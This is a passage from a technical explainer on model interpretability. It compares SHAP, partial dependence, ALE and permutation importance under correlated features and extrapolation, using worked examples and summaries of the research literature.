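The size of an interaction isn't enough to assign these labels. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are each high in half of the cases. If a model returns 1 when at least one is high, then in a case where both are high, each makes the other redundant, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If the model instead returns 1 only when both are high, then in a case where only x1 is high, x2 gates x1, and the interaction is again −0.25 (0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25).

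Oh tested how much the labels add to SHAP values, using random forests on four real datasets. Among pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values, 45% to 57% had different labels. The test included only labels that were stable when Oh resampled the background data, about a quarter of the total. In simulations with known answers, the method identified gated features correctly 76% of the time and redundant ones 74%. It was slightly worse than specialised interaction measures at finding which features interact.

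*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) addresses a different target, how much each feature helps to predict the outcome in the data. It divides each importance score into a standalone part, a part due to interactions and a part due to dependence between features. In a house-price example, longitude and latitude predicted little on their own but a great deal together. Distance from the ocean was useful alone, but the two coordinates together could replace it.

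The interaction and dependence parts can cancel out. König and colleagues construct two datasets, one with neither interaction nor dependence and one with both. In both datasets, each of the two features alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it. Any score based only on these percentages is therefore the same for both datasets.

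## How correlated features separate partial dependence, ALE and permutation importance

Correlation between features can make the tools disagree in two ways. First, marginal replacement evaluates the model at combinations that never occur in the data, such as a retired 30-year-old, where the model's predictions may be arbitrary. Second, the tools average over different cases. Partial dependence uses every case at each point of its curve, while ALE uses only the cases near that point, so the two curves can differ even if the model's predictions are right everywhere.

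### Averages over different cases

Let x1 and x2 be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Among cases with a given x1, the average of x2 is r·x1. If r = 0.9, cases with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.8.

A third method, useful to compare with partial dependence and ALE, is the conditional average that Friedman rejected, which is the mean prediction among cases with a given x1. Apley calls the graph of this average an M-plot, for "marginal plot", although it uses conditional replacement.

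For f = x1 + x2, partial dependence adds the overall average of x2, which is 0, to x1, so its slope is 1. The M-plot adds r·x1, so its slope is 1 + r. ALE also has a slope of 1, because raising x1 by one unit raises every prediction by 1.

For f = x1·x2, the three curves have different shapes:

- Partial dependence is x1 times the overall average of x2, so it is 0 everywhere.
- The M-plot is x1 times r·x1, or r·x1². The average of x1² is 1, so the centred curve is r(x1² − 1).
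- For ALE, the slope for each case is its value of x2, which averages r·x1 among cases near x1. Adding up these slopes gives r·x1²/2, and centring gives r(x1² − 1)/2.

| Model | Partial dependence | ALE | M-plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | x1 | x1 | (1 + r)·x1 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | r(x1² − 1)/2 | r(x1² − 1) |
| x1·x2, height at x1 = 2 when r = 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 | 2.70 |

Fumagalli and colleagues derive general formulas for conditional replacement, which give the same M-plots. For each model, the three curves coincide if r = 0.

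### Why ALE does not mix the effects

As x1 increases, the M-plot changes both because x1 itself changes and because the average covers different cases, which tend to have a higher x2. In the additive model, the change in x1 contributes 1 to the slope and the change in cases contributes r. In the product model, each contributes r·x1.

ALE keeps only the contribution of x1 because each comparison changes x1 within a single case and holds that case's other features fixed. Apley likens this to paired differences in statistics, where comparing each subject with itself cancels out other differences between subjects.

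An M-plot can show an effect for a feature that the model ignores. If f = x2, the M-plot for x1 has slope r, while partial dependence and ALE are both flat. Apley compares this to omitted variable bias, in which a regression of the outcome on x1 alone attributes part of x2's effect to x1. The M-plot correctly shows the average prediction for cases with a given x1, but not how the model uses x1. SHAP with conditional replacement can give an unused feature a nonzero attribution for the same reason.

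### What ALE loses when features interact

In the product model with r = 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped, falling from 1.35 at x1 = −2 to −0.45 at x1 = 0 and returning to 1.35 at x1 = 2. But every individual case has a straight ICE curve with slope x2. A typical case at x1 = −2 has x2 = −1.8 and a prediction of 3.6. Raising its x1 to 2 lowers the prediction to −3.6, while the ALE curve shows no net change between those points. The ALE curve rises on the right because that half is computed from other cases, most of which have a positive x2.

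An ALE curve adds up many small effects, each of which holds only near the cases that produced it. Apley warns against reading the curve as the result of moving one feature over its whole range while the others stay fixed. With strongly correlated features, that would take a case far outside the data.

If the model is a product of a function of x1 and a function of the other features, partial dependence recovers the shape of the x1 function even when the features are correlated, unless the other function averages zero, as it does here. ALE is only sure to recover that shape if x1 is independent of the other features. Apley doubts that this advantage matters much, since a main effect means little on its own when interactions are strong, and recommends also plotting the joint effect of the two features.

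For x1·x2, the joint ALE term is x1·x2 − r(x1² + x2²)/2. Adding the two ALE main effects and the average prediction, r, to this term gives exactly x1·x2. The joint partial dependence term is x1·x2. Both tools therefore recover the whole model, but they divide it differently between main effects and interaction.

### Predictions outside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann (2026) write in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that extrapolation is straightforward for parametric models, which assume a fixed formula, but challenging for nonparametric ones. A straight line extends beyond the data in only one way, but a random forest's predictions there depend on where its trees happened to split.

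Suppose half of the training cases have x1 = x2 = 0 and outcome 0, and the other half have x1 = x2 = 1 and outcome 1. The true rule is y = x1, but a tree can separate the two groups equally well by splitting on x2. If half of a forest's trees split on x1 and the other half on x2, the forest is right on every training case. It predicts 0.5 for the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur.

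Shuffling x2 changes its value in about half of the cases. The predictions for those cases are then off by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to their squared error, so x2 has a permutation importance of 0.125, as does x1. A model that used the true rule would give scores of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. A third model could fit the training data just as well but predict 10 for both missing combinations, which would give each feature a score of 45.25. All three models have zero error before shuffling, so their scores depend entirely on predictions for cases that do not exist.

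Apley shows the same problem in partial dependence with simulated data. In 200 cases, x1 and x2 were almost equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted these data but overestimated the outcome where x1 was small and x2 was large, a region with no cases. The partial dependence curve for x1 was therefore much too high at small values, while the ALE curve stayed close to the true straight line.

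Apley then trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets with some noise in the outcome. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. The networks' cross-validated R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains) was about 0.97, close to the theoretical maximum, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

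The true rule in these simulations was additive, and partial dependence and ALE both recover any additive model. A large gap between their curves therefore means that the fitted model has interactions, though these may exist only where there are no data.

Apley's example with real data is a neural network trained on 17,393 hours of bike rentals. As the "feels-like" temperature increases, the ALE curve rises until about 26°C and then falls, while the partial dependence curve keeps rising past 40°C. Apley attributes the difference to extrapolation and prefers the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense.

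The example shows a serious conflict but doesn't establish its cause. Interactions can make the curves differ even without extrapolation error, as they do for x1·x2. Common sense may also be a poor guide here, because it concerns hot weather as a whole, while the ALE curve varies the feels-like temperature and holds the measured temperature fixed. Conflicts this large may not be typical, and the two tools scored about the same in Selbæk and Hammer's test.

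### Which models overrate correlated features

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested permutation importance on data from a known linear rule. Zhou joined them as an author of the 2021 journal version. The rule has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

The noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent, except that x1 and x2 have a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. The first five features have the same coefficient, so x1 and x2 should get the same score as x3, x4 and x5.

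Hooker and Mentch trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on simulated datasets of 2,000 cases. When x1 and x2 were independent, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, linear models kept the correct order, but random forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient.

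Permutation importance overrates correlated features only when the model is also flexible and its predictions are unreliable outside the data. In a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's permutation importance on the training data depends only on its coefficient and variance, however correlated it is with other features.

To find the reason, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler rule, y = x1 plus noise, with an irrelevant x2 that was strongly correlated with x1. Where there were data, the random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from cases at one end of the data or the other, depending on the tree's splits. Shuffling x2 moved many cases into those corners, so their predictions changed and x2 appeared important.

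This explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance but not why x1 and x2 both gain in the ten-feature design. Hooker and Mentch suggest that two correlated features with similar effects produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. Forests tend to flatten effects near the ends of a feature's range, and more splits reduce this flattening.

Hooker and Mentch found a different problem in neural networks. When they trained 100 networks on data from the simpler rule, the predictions varied much more away from the training data than near it. This variation increased the error after shuffling and made the partial dependence and ICE curves less stable.

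In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of only 0.8, even a weak correlation made them look more important than x3, x4 and x5 in small samples. As the sample grew, this effect disappeared for weak correlations and shrank for strong ones.

Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by the rule that generated the data, which is the right standard for learning about the world but less suitable for explaining a fixed model. In the example with two groups of cases, half of the forest's trees split on x2, so a score above zero describes the forest correctly. The size of the score is harder to defend, because it depends on predictions the forest may never have to make.

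### Ordinary and conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids impossible cases by drawing a feature's replacement values from its distribution given the other features. It also gives correlated features lower scores than ordinary permutation does, even if the model extrapolates perfectly.

We again use f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, and assume that the model is exact. Replacing x1 with a new value x1′ changes the prediction by x1′ − x1, so permutation importance is the average of (x1′ − x1)², which is twice the variance of the distribution that both values come from. Ordinary permutation draws from all cases, where the variance of x1 is 1, and gives 2. Conditional permutation draws from cases with the same x2, where the variance of x1 is 1 − r², and gives 2(1 − r²). At r = 0.9, the two scores are 2 and 0.38.

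We can check these figures by hand with features that are −1 or 1. A correlation of 0.9 means x1 and x2 match in 95% of cases. Ordinary permutation changes x1 in half the cases, and each change adds 4 to the squared error, so the average increase is 2. Conditional permutation gives x1 the same value as x2 with probability 0.95. The old and new values of x1 therefore differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the average increase is 4 × 0.095 = 0.38.

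Both scores are correct. Ordinary permutation measures how much the model uses x1, while conditional permutation measures how much the model gains from information in x1 that x2 does not contain. If the features are identical, x1 contains no extra information, so its conditional score is 0 even though the model still adds x1 to every prediction.

Suppose an auditor is checking a model that gives a large weight to an applicant's ethnicity, and postcode nearly determines ethnicity. Conditional permutation would give ethnicity a score near zero, so an auditor who relied on it could miss the model's direct use of ethnicity. However, a high score from ordinary permutation would be a poor reason for a hospital to keep paying for a blood test if other tests contain almost the same information.

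Conditional permutation also requires the distribution of each feature given all the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate it because they had generated the data. In practice, an analyst has to estimate it with another model, and errors in that model affect the scores.

### Retraining without the feature

The older method of deleting a feature and retraining also measures what the feature adds. For f = x1 + x2, the best model without x1 predicts (1 + r)·x2, because r·x2 is the best guess for x1. Its average squared error is 1 − r², or 0.19 at r = 0.9, which is half of the conditional permutation score. Hooker and Mentch prove that this relationship holds, apart from a small sampling term, for linear models whose features depend linearly on one another.

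| Measure, f = x1 + x2 | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation of x1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation of x1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Retraining without x1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Retraining without x1 and x2 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |

At r = 0.9, losing either feature raises the error by only 0.19, but losing both raises it by 3.8, the entire variance of the outcome. An analyst who discarded every low-scoring feature could therefore discard both. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or permuting pairs of features together and retraining, because scores for single features don't measure joint importance.

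They also tested two versions of retraining that keep the number of features the same. The analyst either shuffles the column or redraws it conditionally on the others, then trains a new model on the altered data. In the ten-feature design, both versions ranked the features in the same order as conditional permutation and deleting the feature did, apart from random variation. All four methods ranked x1 and x2 lower when these were correlated.

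On real bike-rental data, Hooker and Mentch compared a random forest's out-of-bag permutation importance with the importance they got by shuffling each feature and retraining the forest. Many of the 14 features ranked similarly under both methods. But temperature looked important by permutation and quite unimportant after retraining, so an analyst using permutation importance to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

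Retraining scores are hard to interpret when features interact. Correlation makes a feature easier to replace, but an interaction makes it harder to do without, and the two effects can cancel, as they do in one of the datasets König and colleagues constructed.

Because it compares two models, retraining is better suited to deciding which features to collect than to explaining a model already in use.

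### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues propose ways to replace feature values without creating impossible cases. They start from a method by Fisher and colleagues, which predicts x1 from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back to the predictions. The new values are more plausible than those from an ordinary shuffle, but some still fall outside the possible range. If x1 lies between 0 and 1 and its predicted value is 0.95, adding an error of 0.1 gives 1.05.

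Their first method therefore converts each feature to a normal scale by the rank of its values, shuffles the prediction errors on that scale and converts the results back. No result can then be lower than the lowest observed value. Borgonovo and colleagues state that the new cases have the same distribution as the original ones if the features are jointly normal on the converted scale, a condition called a Gaussian copula. Their second method uses the same conversion but draws replacements from knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the originals and their correlations.

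The ten-feature simulation was repeated 50 times with a correlation of 0.9. In the linear model and the neural network, ordinary permutation gave x1 and x2 roughly the same scores as when they are independent. In the random forest, it gave them higher scores. With either restricted method, the scores in the linear model and the neural network came close to the theoretical conditional value. The random forest's scores varied more.

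Hooker and Mentch judge x1 by its coefficient, so it should tie with x3, x4 and x5, and its ordinary permutation score should be 0.167 at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues use the conditional value, which falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises and puts x1 below x7, whose coefficient is only 0.5. Compared with the conditional value, even the linear model's ordinary score is far too high. Extrapolation error can hardly explain that gap, because the linear model had the right form and explained about 99% of the variance. Only the random forest's score was too high by both standards.

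Their results for house prices in Boston are stronger evidence of extrapolation error. One model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling ZN, a measure of land zoning, raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so after the shuffle the model did far worse than predicting the average price for every case. The importance of ZN fell to about 0.72 with the first restricted method but only to 54 with knockoffs, so the two methods can disagree.

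SHAP values for the same regression were just as implausible. In one case, the predicted price was 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), but the property-tax feature had a SHAP value of 448. SHAP calculated this value by combining the case's feature values with those of other cases, and the regression predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of these combinations.

These extremes depend on the model. Predictions from a model that multiplies features can grow without limit outside the data, while a random forest averages observed outcomes, so it cannot predict a price beyond their range. Extrapolation affected the forest much less. For the neural network, the ordinary permutation importance of RAD, a measure of highway access, was about four times its restricted score. A ratio that large can occur without extrapolation error. For f = x1 + x2 at r = 0.9, where the model is exact, ordinary permutation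 gives more than five times the conditional score.

Borgonovo and colleagues state that SHAP and ALE also suffer from extrapolation. The Boston example supports this for SHAP with marginal replacement, but the evidence for ALE is weaker. They note that ALE keeps new cases near the original ones, so the risk depends on the width of the intervals.

Borgonovo and colleagues also turned ALE into two importance scores and tested them in the ten-feature simulation. The first score averages half the squared change in prediction across each interval. Its values were far from the conditional ones. They attribute this to extrapolation, but the score's definition also contributes because it makes the score depend on interval width. For a linear effect with a coefficient of 1 and ten equal intervals from 0 to 1, each change is 0.1 and the score is 0.005, however well the model extrapolates. The second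 score uses squared slopes, so it does not depend on interval width for linear effects. It ranked x1 and x2 level with x3, x4 and x5, as a ranking by coefficient would.

### The case for partial dependence

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables …”*, distinguishes between explaining a machine and explaining the real world. When explaining the machine, f is fixed, and its prediction for a retired 30-year-old is a fact about f even if no such person exists. It is right to include such predictions in partial dependence if the model may receive unusual inputs, such as those from an online form that accepts any combination of answers.

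Partial dependence can also describe the real world under certain conditions. Zhao and Hastie point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that its formula is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which estimates causal effects from observational data. The adjustment averages the expected outcome at a given x1 over the whole population's values of the other features.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. A model correctly predicts the length of stay in days:

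| Patients | Without the drug | With the drug | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mild | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Among treated patients, 80% are severe, so their average predicted stay is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0 days. Among untreated patients, 20% are severe, so their average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 days. An M-plot would make the drug appear to add 1.8 days. Partial dependence instead averages the predictions for all patients, first with everyone treated and then with no one treated. These averages are 5.5 and 7 days, so the drug saves 1.5 days. This is its true average effect if severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and length of stay.

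For a feature with two values, Zhao defines ALE as the average change among cases with the lower value. In the hospital example, these are the untreated patients, whom the drug would save an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 days. Partial dependence and ALE are both right about the model. They differ only because severely ill patients, who benefit more, are rarer among the untreated than among all patients.

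Partial dependence can be read causally only if the other features account for every common cause of x1 and the outcome, and none of them is a consequence of x1. If the model included a blood test taken after treatment, partial dependence would hold the test result fixed and miss any benefit that worked through what the test measures. The model must also predict well, and every relevant combination of x1 and the other features must be possible. Zhao connects this last condition, known as overlap, with the extrapolation problem. If doctors gave the drug to every severe patient and no mild one, the data could not show how long either group would have stayed under the other treatment.

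ALE can also be interpreted causally as a natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing x1 while the other features keep the values they would have had without the change. This interpretation requires that x1 and the other features have no common cause and that the other features do not influence x1. The hospital example violates the second condition because severity affects who gets the drug.

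Zhao goes further and argues that explanations of a black-box model are really meaningful only when they are causal. In one of Zhao's examples, a model returns x2, which is −1 or 1 at random, and ignores x1. If x2 is itself the product of x1 and a hidden random sign, changing x1 in the real world would change x2 and therefore the prediction. Whether x1 affects the prediction thus depends on where x2 comes from. That matters to someone who can change x1, but not to an analyst who only wants to know which columns the model uses, because it uses x2 and not x1 in either case.

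## Why SHAP has several answers for one prediction

SHAP can give several answers for the same prediction, even when every calculation is exact, because Shapley's formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), the prediction when we know only the features in S. In practice, the absent features can take their values from one fixed reference case, from the background data as a whole (marginal replacement), or from cases that match the known features (conditional replacement).

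Ordinary and conditional permutation importance also differ in whether they use marginal or conditional replacement. In the SHAP literature, "interventional" and "off-manifold" usually mean marginal, while "observational" and "on-manifold" mean conditional. The manifold is the part of the input space where real cases lie.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Let f = x1, and let x1 and x2 be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The average prediction is 0. Once we know x1, the prediction is x1 under either rule. The rules differ only when we know x2 but not x1. Marginal replacement then gives the overall average of x1, which is 0. Conditional replacement gives r·x2, the average of x1 among cases with that x2.

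With marginal replacement, x1 adds x1 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so the SHAP values are (x1, 0). With conditional replacement, the order matters:

- If x1 comes first, it adds x1, and x2 then adds 0.
- If x2 comes first, it adds r·x2, and x1 then adds x1 − r·x2.

Averaging the two orders gives x1 − r·x2/2 for x1 and r·x2/2 for x2. For r = 0.8, the results in two cases are:

| Case | Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
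|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | conditional | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0.2, 1) | marginal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, 1) | conditional | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the first case, x2 gets 40% of the credit although the model doesn't use it. In the second, x1 is above its average and the model adds it to the prediction, but its conditional attribution is negative because its actual value, 0.2, is below the 0.8 expected from knowing only that x2 = 1.

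Conditional replacement also moves credit between features that the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the case (1, 1, 1). The marginal SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8 and x1 is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body-mass index to the list of features to explain, although the model did not use it. Its marginal SHAP values were zero, but its conditional values were not, and including it reduced the conditional importance of the other features.

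### Choosing the reference and the background data

The attribution also depends on the reference the analyst compares the case with. For f = x1 at x1 = 1, a reference of 0 gives x1 an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1, and a reference of 3 gives 1 − 3 = −2. If x1 is an applicant's credit score on some scale, 0 could be the average among all applicants and 3 the average among those who got a loan. Both attributions are right, because the score is above the first average and below the second.

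In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat this dependence as useful. For a rejected applicant, they suggest a reference case with the same age and other unchangeable features. Those features then get zero credit, and all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. But they concede that sometimes there is no obvious reference, and that averaging over many is then an alternative.

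That averaging is called marginal replacement. In a non-linear model, it can give different attributions from using the average case as a single reference. Suppose f = x1², where x1 again has mean 0 and variance 1. At x1 = 1, the model predicts 1. It predicts 0 for the average case, so using that case as the reference gives x1 an attribution of 1. The average prediction over the background data is 1, so marginal replacement gives x1 an attribution of 0.

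Even marginal replacement has two versions. Both versions break the link between known and absent features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the first keeps the links among the absent features, because it draws them together. The second draws each absent feature separately, which breaks those links too. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with f = x1·x2, where half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Drawing both features together gives an average prediction of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25. In the case (1, 1), each feature therefore gets an attribution of 0.25 in the first version and 0.375 in the second.

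### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement with a causal argument. An explanation of a prediction is about the algorithm, whose inputs cause its output. To find out what an input contributes, we have to intervene on it by setting its value ourselves. This does not change the other inputs, so they keep their usual joint distribution, and the average is taken over that marginal distribution.

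Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Age and retirement status are linked in the world, but a program accepts any combination of the two. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the real characteristics affect each other. On this view, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the wrong average, the conditional one, and then computed the right one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

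Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from the Dummy axiom, under which a feature that the model never uses should get zero attribution. Shapley's original axioms don't guarantee this because they apply to v rather than f. In the example with f = x1, conditional replacement makes v depend on x2 even though f does not. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

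They also prove that, under some technical conditions, the fixed-reference rule is the only attribution method that satisfies Dummy and four other axioms. This closes part of the gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which does not specify v, but the analyst must still choose the reference case.

Janzing and colleagues support their argument with experiments on linear models, in which the marginal values had smaller errors than the conditional ones. These experiments add little, because they measured error against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value of a linear model.

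### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead treat v(S) as an estimate of the prediction for this particular case, made by someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. For f = x1 with r = 0.8 and x2 = 1, guessing 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.36, while the marginal guess of 0, which ignores the correlation, has an error of 1.

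If we accept the conditional definition, marginal SHAP values are approximations, and sometimes poor ones. Aas and colleagues simulated models with three and ten features and calculated the conditional values directly. In a ten-feature simulation with skewed data, KernelSHAP, which uses marginal replacement, had an average error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best of their own methods. These errors measure the distance from the conditional values, so this comparison, like the one by Janzing and colleagues, assumes in advance which values are correct. It does show that the two rules can give very different values.

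Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default, sorting its 28 features into 12 groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk of default most under conditional replacement lowered it most under marginal replacement.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds the problem of extrapolation. Two models that agree on all real cases can get different marginal explanations if they extrapolate differently, but their conditional explanations are always the same.

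To show that this causes errors, Frye and colleagues simulated data with 20 features. In normal cases, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five largest SHAP values. The marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

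The replacement caused this by mixing features from a "0" case with features from a "1" case, which creates a new outlier. The calculation therefore compared a real outlier with artificial ones. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the forest does give those mixtures high scores. But someone who asks why a case is unusual wants to compare it with normal cases, and marginal replacement doesn't provide them here.

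Estimating the conditional averages is the main practical difficulty, since d features have 2^d possible sets. The data alone rarely suffice. If no other case has exactly the same age or income as the one being explained, conditioning on either leaves only that case. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over the orders gives all features equal shares, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. Analysts can include nearby cases, but the attributions depend on how close a case must be to be included. Aas and colleagues assume a particular distribution for some sets of features and use nearby cases for others. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the averages with large models trained in advance for tabular prediction.

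### Reading a column or using its information

Suppose x1 is a score that a lender assigns to each postcode, x2 records ethnicity, and the lending model is f = x1. With r = 0.8, ethnicity gets 0 under marginal replacement and 0.4 under conditional replacement in the case (1, 1). An auditor checking whether the model uses the ethnicity column needs the marginal value. If the auditor suspects instead that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the marginal value is no help, but the conditional value is at least a warning.

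Frye and colleagues have the best evidence for the second auditor. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data. The new model's marginal SHAP value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both models. A company could use this technique to pass an audit based on marginal SHAP values while making nearly the same decisions as before.

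The conditional rule has the opposite weakness. If x1 and x2 always match, the models f = x1 and g = x2 both get conditional values of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), so the auditor cannot tell from these values which model uses ethnicity. A nonzero value for an unused feature is also weak evidence of a proxy, because any feature correlated with a used one can get credit. Chen and colleagues note that analysts can look for proxies in other ways, such as checking correlations directly.

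Marginal replacement is less safe for the first auditor than the Dummy axiom suggests. The axiom guarantees zero credit for any feature the model doesn't use, but the model may still use a feature that gets zero credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that marginal replacement creates. The sensitive feature got no credit. If the model's owner has a reason to hide something, the auditor should also test the model on real or realistic cases.

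Some researchers reject the Dummy axiom in its usual form. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) requires zero credit only for a feature that neither the model nor the data distribution depends on. A feature the model doesn't use may then get credit because it affects how likely a case is. This is consistent, but the attribution now reflects the data as well as the model, and a reader who takes it as a fact about the model alone will misunderstand it.

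### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two rules depends on whether the analyst wants to learn about the model or the data. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

Their example of explaining the model uses a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This had to happen, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly the marginal SHAP value. The example therefore illustrates what marginal values are good for, but isn't independent evidence for them.

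It also covers only changes to the numbers fed into the program. An applicant who takes a better-paid job may change several features at once. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for such links with another rule, based on what would happen if someone changed the features in the real world. This rule requires a diagram of which features cause which. In the example with f = x1, if x2 causes x1, the rule gives 0.6 to x1 and 0.4 to x2. If x1 causes x2, or if a hidden third variable causes both, it gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. "Interventional" SHAP values, despite their name, ignore these causal relationships.

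Chen and colleagues tested SHAP as a way to learn about data, using measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments doesn't care which ones a particular model used. König and colleagues likewise reject marginal replacement for learning about data.

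An elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, recovered the genes about as well under marginal replacement as the original model did under conditional replacement. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Frye and colleagues show why conditional values suit this purpose. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, its conditional v(S) is the probability of that outcome given the features in S, so the attributions describe how knowing each feature changes that probability. They checked this on a drug-use survey with ten yes-or-no features by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional SHAP value in the original forest.

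### Objections to both rules

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a catch-22. Marginal replacement relies on predictions for impossible cases. If a dataset contains x1, x2 and their product as a third feature, replacing the product alone nearly always leaves a value that doesn't equal x1 times x2. Conditional replacement avoids this, but its results depend on which features the analyst lists.

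Suppose a model computes f = A·B, where A and B are independent with mean 0, and we want to explain its prediction for A = B = 1. The prediction is 1, and the average prediction stays at 0 until we know both features, so each gets 0.5. If the analyst also lists C, an exact copy of B, the average prediction rises to 1 once we know A and either copy. A completes the pair whenever it doesn't come first, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so A gets 2/3. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each gets 1/6.

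| Features listed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The model is the same, but A and B were tied before, and now A gets four times as much credit as B. Even B and C together get less than B did alone. With marginal replacement, adding a column that the model does not read doesn't change the credit that A and B get.

Other objections apply even when features are independent and the two rules agree. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the prediction is 2, the average prediction is 0, and the SHAP value is +2. The prediction is already at its maximum, but a person might take the positive SHAP value to mean that a higher x would raise it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal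 set of feature values that is enough to guarantee the prediction. It proves that such a feature can get more credit than a relevant one. The credit SHAP gave to the district of small flats in the earlier rent model is a milder form of this problem.

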